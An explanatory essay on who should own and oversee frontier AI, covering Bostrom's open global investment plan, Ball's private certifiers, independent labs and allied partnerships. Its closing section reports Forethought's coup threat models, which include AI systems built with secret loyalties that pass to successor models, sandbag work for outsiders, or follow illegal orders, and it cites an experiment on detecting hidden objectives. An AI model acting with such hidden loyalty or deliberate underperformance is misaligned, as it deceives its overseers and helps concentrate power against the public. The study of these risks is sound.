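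Instead of government ownership, Thierer favors broad taxes and regulations that apply to every industry. The government could tax AI companies' profits if they became enormous, and prosecute anyone who used a model for fraud. But these laws mostly take effect after the damage is done. Ball (2025), who is as wary of central regulators as Thierer, gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* of AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Punishment afterwards would be even less useful for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

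### Speech and state power

The constitutional argument starts from the likelihood that people will get much of their information through AI. Somebody has to decide which sources a model should rely on and which requests it should refuse, and under state ownership these become political decisions. The Washington Examiner article gives the hypothetical example of a model that gives more weight to the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times depending on who is in office. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who fears more broadly that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort the production of knowledge.

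Thierer's evidence comes from broadcasting, where the government controls the airwaves and licenses stations to use them. According to the R Street Institute essay, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke licences because he disliked coverage of the Iran war and late-night television jokes about Trump.

Those broadcasters were private companies too, but officials could still threaten them because their licence conditions were vague. Private ownership still makes a legal difference. A private broadcaster or AI company can sue when officials punish it for what it publishes, because the First Amendment protects its speech against the government. The amendment puts far fewer limits on the government's own speech, so a citizen who disliked the political slant of a state-owned model would have a much weaker case. The broadcasting example supports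 private ownership combined with licence conditions that are narrow and specific enough to stop officials from using a safety rule to punish an opinion.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the most detailed plan for a private project that would share power with a government. The plan centers on a company that sells shares to almost anyone in the world. Buyers could include individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, even those of rival countries, perhaps with a limit of about 20% for any one country. The company might sell ordinary shares to everyone and reserve shares with more votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. Its charter would also strengthen the board by having it meet more often than usual and giving it more resources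 to check what the managers do.

The government of the company's home country, presumably the United States, would set the rules. It could bar the company from releasing an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety and security standards, and insist on vetting the technical staff.

In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose a punitive tax on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, but he thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. The company could protect itself further by placing some of its data centres abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.

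The plan could involve one leading company or several. If there were one, the government might subsidise it, make it harder for competitors to get chips and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy those competitors. With several, the government would do none of this, and the industry would look much as it does now. Bostrom doesn't say which version is better.

He prefers this plan to a government project partly because it relies on property and company law, which courts have long applied, instead of a hastily designed new institution. It also doesn't need a treaty or huge public funding. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the company and so have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. A rival state could buy a share of the profits and some influence, which might make it a little less inclined to race or to sabotage the project.

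The industry was already fairly close to the plan when Bostrom wrote the paper in June 2025. Google's parent company and Meta were publicly traded, though a few people controlled each of them, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. CoinGape reports that Anthropic has since filed for a public listing. The main parts of the plan still missing are the government's promises and its binding safety rules.

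### Who can stop a dangerous training run?

Bostrom argues that a private company working under a government creates a "dual veto". Both must agree to something before it happens, whereas in a state project the government's agreement is enough.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that it expects to do most of the design work on its successor. Safety tests on the current model have given ambiguous results. Some staff want to wait three months, but others think a competitor will train one first if they do.

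| Arrangement | Who must agree to the run | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Private company under present US federal rules | The company | The company |
| Open global investment, one company | The company and the government | Either of them |
| Open global investment, several companies | The government and any one company | The government; each company can block only its own run |
| State project | The government | The government, including Congress if it knows about the run and cuts the funds |

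In a state project, the director might ask the president to decide whether to go ahead with a run. Scientists could object or resign, but they couldn't stop the run if the president wanted it. With one private company, the managers would need their board's support and then the regulator's consent. Shareholders wouldn't vote on the run, but those with enough votes could replace the board.

A company's power to refuse matters most when the government is in a hurry. If a president wanted a model before an election or a war, the director of a state laboratory would have to obey or leave. A private company's board could refuse, and the government would then have to persuade it, change the law or find a legal way to compel it.

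The argument does not defend present American policy, as the first row of the table shows. Federal safety testing is voluntary, so the United States has the company's veto but no dependable government veto. Bostrom's argument requires much stricter regulation, which is compatible with private ownership. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a private company's drug trial before the first patient takes the drug, and can later refuse to let the company sell it. A government could apply similar rules to training runs. California already regulates private developers more than the federal government does. Its 2025 law requires them to disclose risks and report incidents, and protects employees who raise the alarm, according to Nolan (2025).

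#### How competition weakens the second veto

When several companies compete, one company's caution may achieve very little. Bostrom says that if one company declines to develop a harmful product, another may make it and take the profit. He also accepts that a developer has less room to pause for safety work when its competitors are close behind.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run is dangerous and that any one decision-maker has a 20% chance of approving it by mistake. A state project with one decision-maker would go ahead 20% of the time. If a company and the government judge the run independently and either can veto it, it goes ahead only 4% of the time, because both have to be wrong. But if five companies each consider such a run, and the government judges each one separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 18%, almost as high as with the state project.

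The 4% figure assumes that the company and the government make mistakes independently. If they rely on the same test results and advisers, it rises towards 20%. A second veto also blocks more safe runs. If each party wrongly refuses a safe run 20% of the time, a state project with one veto blocks 20% of safe runs, while a company and a government with separate vetoes block 36%. This will matter more to people whose main worry is falling behind China than to those more worried about the model itself.

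Bostrom's remedy for racing is private development by a single company, which the government could bring about by licensing only one. This would restore the company's veto but give up most of the market argument, since no competitors would be left to try other ideas. The company would be the kind of protected monopoly that Kahn spent years trying to abolish. A safety rule that binds every developer equally is a better reply for anyone who wants to keep the market argument. If all developers had to complete the same tests before a large training run, a company would gain nothing by skipping them. The rule would depend entirely on the government's ability to enforce it, and it wouldn't slow down developers in other countries.

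A state project wouldn't end the international AI race either. Bostrom thinks it would make the race worse, because foreign countries would have no share in the project. He admits that the chance to buy shares in a private company isn't currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. They would expect the United States to keep the most powerful systems for itself, whoever owned the company.

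### Who the shareholders would be

Bostrom argues that ownership of an AI project by the United States would be more unequal than private share ownership, because it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Share ownership is also very unequal, since most people own no shares, a few own a great many, and the richest 1% hold almost half of global wealth. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. His estimate for an American state project is about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say and an equal share of the benefits.

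The comparison is correct, but its conclusion depends on which kind of inequality matters. The state project does badly on this measure because so many people would have no share, but its ownership would be less concentrated at the top. If 4.2% of the world's people shared it equally, any 1% of the world's people could hold at most about 24% of it. In a company whose ownership followed global wealth, the richest 1% would hold roughly twice that. Bostrom's plan might therefore appeal more to someone worried about poor countries than to someone worried about a small ruling group.

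Bostrom's estimate also measures share ownership, not voting power. In his example, the strongest class of shares carries 1,000 votes each and the weakest carries one. If founders held just 1% of the company in the strongest class and everyone else held the weakest, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree to that.

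Bostrom also replies that poor people need not buy shares themselves. Their governments, churches or charities could buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. Governments would also tax the profits and could spend the money on public services. But most of the tax would go to the country where the company was based. Bostrom recognises that this gives other countries a reason to prefer a joint project between governments, such as the one Forethought proposes.

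### When the government puts pressure on the company

A veto gives a company little power if it is afraid to use it. Bostrom points out that the US government has a lot of control over defence contractors it doesn't own. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what they may tell foreigners, puts inspectors in their factories and can require them to fill its orders first. He thinks an AI company might be even easier to control. Defence firms protect themselves partly by spreading factories and jobs across important political districts. An AI company employs relatively few people, could make enormous profits and might be blamed for mass unemployment, so it would have fewer political allies if the government tried to control it.

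The power to block unsafe training runs could make this worse. Officials who can delay a run because of a failed safety test could also find a reason to delay one after the company refused a request from the president. Bostrom expects that if AI improved very quickly, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, and the company and the government would have to work together even more closely, perhaps with officials inside the company. That would help the government use its veto but make it harder for the company to keep its own.

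Bostrom's defences against the US government seizing an AI company include promises, foreign shareholders and data centres abroad. The most ambitious is a remote off switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's data centres in the United States, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. No single country could shut the data centres down, but two-thirds of the countries together could if the US government tried to seize the company.

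The United States seems very unlikely to let foreign governments switch off its most valuable technology. Storing model weights in several countries would also give thieves more places to attack. Promises are easier to obtain, but a later president could break them. Trump's statement to TIME that he would not nationalise the laboratories is a very informal pledge.

Still, even a weak veto can slow a government down. Officials would usually need a contract dispute, a formal order or a new law to overrule a private board, and each gives the company a chance to go to court or to the press. They could replace the head of a government laboratory much more easily. The second veto is therefore most useful against a government that still obeys its courts and least useful in a coup.

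### Private bodies as regulators

Ball would have private inspectors do some of the work that governments usually do. Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission to license private standards bodies that had enough technical skill and were independent of the industry. Each body would write safety and security standards and, about once a year, audit the developers that chose to join. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because developers now update models too often to certify each version separately.

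In exchange, certified developers couldn't be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Ball compares this to the telephone system, where fraud victims can't sue the phone company. The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own system escaped during testing and caused harm.

The government commission would license bodies, inspect them regularly, investigate complaints and withdraw the licences of those that failed. Courts would still enforce all other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection. The commission would have no general power to write rules for AI, because Ball expects that doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby any central regulator to obstruct the technology. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The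 office that enforces export controls on chips lacks money and modern computers despite support from both parties. CAISI's budget of about $10 million also supports his point.

Ball's plan would not give anyone outside the company a veto over the ambiguous training run. A standards body could warn that the run broke its rules and then withdraw the developer's certificate, but the developer could go ahead anyway and risk lawsuits. It could also have chosen not to join the system at all. The threat of lawsuits may be enough to discourage carelessness about fraud and hacking, but it adds little deterrence against harm so great that the company could never pay for it. Ball's plan would therefore need a government veto as well.

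The usual worry about private certifiers is that they depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave their highest grades to many bad ones. Ball proposes an unusual safeguard against developers choosing the most lenient body. If the commission withdrew a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give each developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. He also suggests limiting hiring from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies.

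This safeguard would work better in an industry with hundreds of developers. There are only a handful at the frontier, so a standards body might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. And if one body certified most of the leading companies, the commission might hesitate to punish it, since doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Public regulators can also become too close to the companies, but the companies can't switch to another regulator.

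California adopted a weaker version of the idea in September 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the developers they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with its own standards of independence, according to CIO Dive.

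The California law drops Ball's main incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so the developer gets no guaranteed protection. This is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to join the scheme, which is voluntary according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

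A legislature could require large AI developers to undergo private audits rather than rely on them to volunteer. The United States already does this with company accounts. Every company on the stock market must pay an outside auditor, and a board set up after the Enron scandal and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission inspects the auditors. The same arrangement for frontier AI would keep the research and most of the inspection private.

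## Proposals for independent research teams

Some scientists and investors would rather have frontier AI research done by teams that take orders from neither a government agency nor a company selling AI products. This differs from private auditing, where an auditor can inspect an AI company but the company still does the research.

A team can be independent in some ways and not in others. A civilian laboratory is free of military command. A team with a guaranteed budget and a board that ministers can't dismiss is free of elected officials, although voters can't remove its leaders either. A team that needs no product revenue and has no investors to repay is not under commercial pressure to release a model before a competitor does. A team that several governments fund is harder for any one of them to direct.

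CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has most of these freedoms. It has no shareholders and doesn't need to sell anything. Its 1953 convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges it to make its results generally available. It does depend on elected officials, because its member governments jointly fund it and sit on its council. Many people who want independent AI research cite CERN as the model, but they mean very different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent opinion on its form, function or purpose.

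### Who would move what

Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to *Nature* in October 2024 that relying only on companies to explore and control AI was dangerous. He suggested CERN as a model for how an international effort might be organised and the resources it might need, according to Internazionale's *L'Europa deve creare un istituto per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). CAIRNE, an association of more than 3,000 European AI researchers, wants a public research centre in the European Union with enough computing power, data and technical staff for large experiments. Researchers there would choose their own aims and could try approaches that companies neglect for commercial reasons. Giuseppe Attardi, one of Italy's AI pioneers, told Internazionale that Europeans had understood the importance of large language models early but had lacked the money to build them.

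These appeals are for an additional laboratory that would operate alongside the companies. Public researchers could check the companies' claims and might find safer methods, but a company could still go ahead with a dangerous training run.

The European Commission has used CERN's name for a more limited plan. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success, but the main investment was in "gigafactories", very large data centres that would give researchers compute without settling who chose the research. A Commission spokeswoman said in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* that the initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might not be able to join.

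Other people would move only safety research to independent teams. NDTV Profit describes Sampura Research, a new non-profit whose founder, Rishub Jain, used to work on safety at Google DeepMind. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that people and AI together were modestly better at spotting vulnerabilities than AI alone. His colleagues didn't think this was worth pursuing much further, but he did. He left Google in May 2026 and has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is supporting the work for 18 months. Sampura plans to build a "judge" that checks AI systems for unsafe behaviour and might ask a human reviewer when it is unsure.

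Independence let Jain continue research that his old team had largely given up. But companies would still build the models he wants to oversee, and they could ignore his results.

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that no laboratory should build AGI until people understand how to do it safely, so moving the work elsewhere would not meet his objection. He wants governments to cap the compute used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Public and non-profit developers could then help build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but doesn't combine all three.

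### Laboratories without a product

Researchers can also leave a company and take their ideas with them. In the past few years many have founded "neolabs", start-ups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded in a two-year period, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often only as a research demonstration.

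Investors give much higher figures. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina. Most of the gap comes from which companies each count includes. The Economist's and Leonis's figures both average about $790 million per laboratory, but Leonis includes companies working on robotics and AI for science.

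Those are large sums for companies that mostly have no revenue, but the 29 laboratories The Economist counted have together raised less than half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a laboratory without a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. SSI's website says that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and that its business model keeps safety and security "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company plans to increase its systems' abilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stays ahead. The statement doesn't commit SSI to publishing research or give anyone outside the company a role in stopping it. In July 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that SSI had only a few dozen employees and hadn't published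 any research describing the technology it was building.

SSI does need investors. It had raised $3 billion by January 2026, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. A reported $5 billion from Nvidia later brought the total to $8 billion. NVIDIA (2026) announced the deal in July without giving the amount. It said that its newest systems would increase SSI's compute tenfold, and that it had obtained rare access to SSI's "closely guarded research" before the deal. Much of the money is likely to return to Nvidia as payment for chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence*. Nvidia is therefore SSI's chip supplier, a part-owner and one of the few outsiders to have seen its research.

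SSI is independent by a strict definition because it isn't selling an AI product, but it would no longer qualify if it succeeded and began selling one.

Freedom from product deadlines also doesn't give a laboratory much reason to publish. The Stanford scientist John Ioannidis and his colleagues looked for papers from 317 private AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily. Many of those companies are ordinary businesses, not neolabs, and the study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI developers often describe their work. But the AI researcher Nur Ahmed's explanation for the result applies to neolabs too. A drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it, while an AI company usually gains little from disclosure.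 Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and its competitors used it without paying. For a neolab with no customers, an unpublished idea may be almost the only thing it has to offer investors.

Whether small laboratories can matter at the frontier depends on whether AI is held back more by a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power. According to Mint, many leading researchers think that models like ChatGPT have reached a dead end, although the large companies disagree. Sutskever says AI is returning to an "age of research" after several years in which developers mostly made models bigger. If he is right, a few dozen people with a better idea could overtake a company with far more chips, though they would probably need many chips themselves soon afterwards. When Sutskever announced the Nvidia deal, he said that SSI now had research worth scaling up and needed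 a big computer to do it.

### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) assumes that progress will keep depending on larger training runs. Belfield expected a single frontier run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster about ten times as much. Start-ups, universities and open-source groups could not afford that. In his view, frontier models would then be trained by large companies, a single national government, or several governments working with companies.

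Belfield prefers a US-led partnership of allied democracies, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike Parisi and CAIRNE, he would eventually move frontier training itself out of separate company projects.

The members would begin with a pilot. They would agree on funding and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. They would then build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model under strict security, with safety tests before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster and bring in the remaining private and national projects. For a specified period, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership.

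The partnership could keep a model in one place and let users in the member countries connect to it. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model for local use. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into the model.

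Belfield treats CERN as a precedent for sharing the cost of very expensive equipment, but he thinks it is a bad guide to which countries should join. Rival countries can work together on particle physics because it has few military uses. AI has many, and the risk of theft is high, so he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He considers the F-35 fighter programme a closer model. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, and each ally's level of access depends partly on how much it pays. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

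Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to the national project for security, because it would involve more people from more countries, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

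Most of the advantages depend on allies having real influence, but he doesn't expect them to have much formal power. Requiring everyone's consent could cause deadlock, and under majority voting the United States could be outvoted. He therefore thinks the US government would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. An ally that strongly disagreed could threaten to leave, which would give it some influence at first because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. But an ally that left couldn't switch off a cluster already running in the United States. A company's position would be worse if the partnership were the only buyer of the best chips, because the company would have nowhere else to train a frontier model.

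Even without votes, the members would make a secret project harder, because they would have to know roughly when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. The partnership could pass some of this information to China to reassure it that the United States wasn't preparing a surprise attack.

Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. If the partnership used these chips, each ally could veto new runs. The United States would probably resist this for the same reason that Belfield expects it to reject consensus voting.

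The companies' spending on data centres has weakened both Belfield's and Aschenbrenner's cases for public money. Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars might mean "betting the company", but the largest companies need less help than he expected. This spending also makes it even harder for a small independent laboratory to keep up.

The partnership would depend less on any one company than today's research does, but it would still depend heavily on one government, so it wouldn't strictly be an independent team.

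### Charities, national laboratories and protected teams

A non-profit developer has no shareholders to repay. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has released the weights, training data and code of its OLMo language models so that other scientists can check and repeat the work. Publishing everything is much safer for a model behind the frontier than for one that can break into computer systems. Non-profits also have difficulty raising enough money for frontier research. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's richest charities, spends about $9 billion a year on all its causes, less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise more money.

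A government could fund an AI laboratory and have a contractor run it. At most of the US Energy Department's laboratories, the contractor hires the staff and manages the research, and the department approves the programme. These laboratories can be very secret, like Los Alamos, or quite open. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs, does no classified research and publishes its science. The scientists don't have to please customers or investors, but officials can redirect the work or give the contract to another contractor.

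A company could also protect a team while keeping it in-house. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. A stronger arrangement might give the team its own board, a budget for several years and the right to publish without product managers' approval. Someone outside the company would have to be able to enforce these terms, because the company would still own the computers and pay the salaries.

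| Design | Owner | Funder | Source of compute | Publication rule | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product (SSI) | Founders and investors | Investors, including Nvidia | Mainly a supplier that is also an investor | No public commitment | The company |
| Non-profit developer | No shareholders; a board controls the assets | Donors and research grants | Rented or donated | The board decides, within the donors' terms | The board; donors can end their support |
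| Contractor-operated laboratory | The government | The legislature, through an agency | Government supercomputers | Open, unless the agency classifies the work | The agency; the contractor can halt unsafe work |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Open to negotiation between governments and companies | Governments, companies and large investors | A jointly purchased cluster | Members share some information; wider publication is undecided | Probably the US government; others can withdraw |
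| Protected team in a company | The company | The company | A reserved share of the company's chips | Whatever the team's charter allows | The company, and the team if its charter says so |

Laboratories like SSI, non-profits and protected company teams would all judge the safety of their own work. A government would need the same legal powers to stop one of them from starting a dangerous training run as it would to stop an ordinary AI company.

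### Leaving the research where it is

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes changing what companies work on rather than who does the work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI systems that automate AI research. If slowing down became necessary, the government would set a threshold at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that passed the threshold incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Companies could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

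Suppose a company had 100,000 chips running AI agents that designed its next model. After passing the threshold, it might use half the chips to test whether the agents could secretly sabotage an experiment, and rent the other half to hospitals and drug companies. The company would keep its staff, model weights and chips, and would still earn some money from them.

Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so most of their recommendations are preparations that would be useful anyway. They want any measure to focus on research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage. They also want it to have few downsides if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than they fear, and to avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power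 in a few companies.

The threshold would be useless if only the companies knew when they had reached it. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill before Congress, would partly address this by requiring developers to periodically give the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

Deciding which research counts as risky would be harder. Making research agents more reliable reduces the danger of accidents, but it also helps the agents build the next model faster. A company would have good reason to call this safety work. The incentive might also have to be enormous, because a company that thought it was a year from superintelligence wouldn't give up its lead for an ordinary tax credit.

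*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a much bigger change, called "Plan A", under which AI research would become public. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, then develop more capable systems slowly, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Governments enforce the limits, partly because each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

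It argues that secrecy makes two dangers worse. Companies that can't see one another's work rush because they fear falling behind, and people may lose control of the resulting AI systems. If one company does keep control, a few people there could command the world's only superintelligent systems for months. With public research, other countries could see what a developer was doing and object before it got too far ahead. It would matter less whether the researchers worked for a company, a charity or a government, because outsiders could check their work in each case.

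Publishing the research would help everyone, including people who ignored the limits. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on keeping this knowledge secret. Plan A could work only if inspectors could find large hidden clusters, since a group with enough chips could use the published methods to train a dangerous model. If the methods improved so much that a small cluster was enough, inspectors might not find it in time. Publishing before the United States and China had a working agreement would speed up the race that the plan is meant to end.

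### Moving one team out of a company

Suppose a company has 50 researchers who direct thousands of AI agents doing research for its next large model, and the company agrees to transfer this team to a new non-profit laboratory.

| | What must move | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| People | The 50 researchers, with engineers to run the cluster, security staff and safety testers | Other researchers, many of whom know the same methods, and the product staff |
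| Models | The weights of the unreleased model behind the agents | Its released models, and a copy of the unreleased one unless it has to delete it |
| Knowledge | Training code, data and records of experiments, including the failures | Copies of the files, and whatever the remaining staff remember |
| Compute | Enough chips, or a long contract that the company can't cancel | The rest of its data centres |
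| Money | A budget for several years | Its customers and their payments |
| Legal rights | Permission to use the company's code and inventions, to publish, and to stop a project | Any rights to the results that the agreement gives it |

The laboratory would need its own copy of the model's weights. If it used the model on the company's computers, the company could monitor the researchers and cut off their access. The researchers would also have to sell any shares in the company, or they could still profit from its success.

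The cost would depend on how many experiments the agents ran. If the team spent a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, it would need about $1 billion a year. At that rate, the $6.5 million that Sampura has raised would last a little over two days. SSI's reported $8 billion would last eight years, not counting salaries and assuming the experiments didn't grow.

Even after the laboratory paid for all this, the company could still automate research. It could easily keep copies of the files, and its remaining staff could build a new team with their chips and knowledge. The agreement would have to ban this, and inspectors would need to see how the company used its data centres. A government able to enforce that ban could also have restricted the research without moving it out of the company. The transfer would mainly change who chose the experiments and whether those people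 had a product to launch.

The agreement would also have to specify who gets the results. If the company received every improvement, it would have all the commercial benefits of automated research, and its competitors would have as much reason to hurry as before. If it received nothing, it would fall behind any competitor that had kept its own team, so it would probably refuse to take part unless the others gave up their teams too. The laboratory could share only its safety methods and withhold those that mainly sped up training, but its researchers would often have to guess which kind they had found.

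## Does government control raise or lower the risk of a seizure of power?

Supporters of government control fear that an AI company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the state, while opponents fear that a president could use it to escape every limit on his office. Both could be right. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how either might happen. It covers seizures of power by a small group or even one person, including in established democracies.

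### Why a ruler might stop needing people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit. If machines could do these jobs, a ruler could replace anyone who objected, and a general strike would achieve little. After a coup, the ruler wouldn't even have to keep its supporters happy, since machines could replace them too.

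A plotter could seize power with only a small part of the armed forces. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's research on military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis most try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army is behind them and wait to see if anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim soon becomes true, even if most soldiers preferred the old government. Davidson thinks the same could happen with military AI. It would be enough for 10% of a country's military AI to secretly obey a plotter if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

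All this concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, which Forethought regarded as far beyond the systems of April 2025. Several of the routes to a coup also require armed forces that have already automated many soldiers' jobs. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He assumed that a plot would have to get through two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which gives 16% when multiplied. While explaining this, he wondered whether he should add the risks from companies and presidents and raise his estimate.

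### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought names three conditions that would make a coup much easier.

Open loyalty, which Forethought calls "singular" loyalty, means that AI systems obey one leader and nobody has to hide it. Suppose a government is close to war and hurries to buy robot soldiers. The president argues that the robots should obey him because he commands the armed forces. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, and in some situations they carry out an illegal order. The president would have precedent on his side, because today's military drones leave their human operators to check whether an instruction is legal. A better rule is also hard to write, because somebody has to decide in advance whom the robots obey if the president and the Supreme Court disagree about what the law says.

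A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A chief executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces might buy weapons that one of its descendants had designed, and nobody outside the company would know about the original order.

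Testers' chances of catching this depend partly on what they can examine. In an experiment that Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that had the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. An owner with something to hide would have a strong reason to let outsiders only question the model.

Exclusive access means one person or a small group can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They might use it to find legal loopholes, win elections, break into military computers or design weapons for an automated factory to build. Some of this gap in access would come from ordinary caution. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a responsible developer wouldn't give the public a model that was very good at hacking. But a chief executive or a president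 might demand an unrestricted version for their own use, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

These conditions reinforce one another. Exclusive access makes a secret loyalty easier to hide, because outside testers have weaker tools. A secretly loyal system can also give its master exclusive access to its best work by doing worse work for everyone else.

### A president, a chief executive and an independent director

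A president can ask for loyalty openly. Davidson told AXRP that a president would do everything in plain sight and claim a legitimate reason at each step, so there would be no secret for anyone to uncover. But presidents don't have exclusive access to the best models today. Companies have those models, and the government would have to intervene heavily in the companies' work to get control of them. A single government project would give a president exclusive access.

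In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier research into a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the most capable systems for himself. His party wins landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. He spies on the population, takes his opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign country to claim emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him. The plan doesn't require robot soldiers, and apart from the technology, it resembles things elected leaders have done. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

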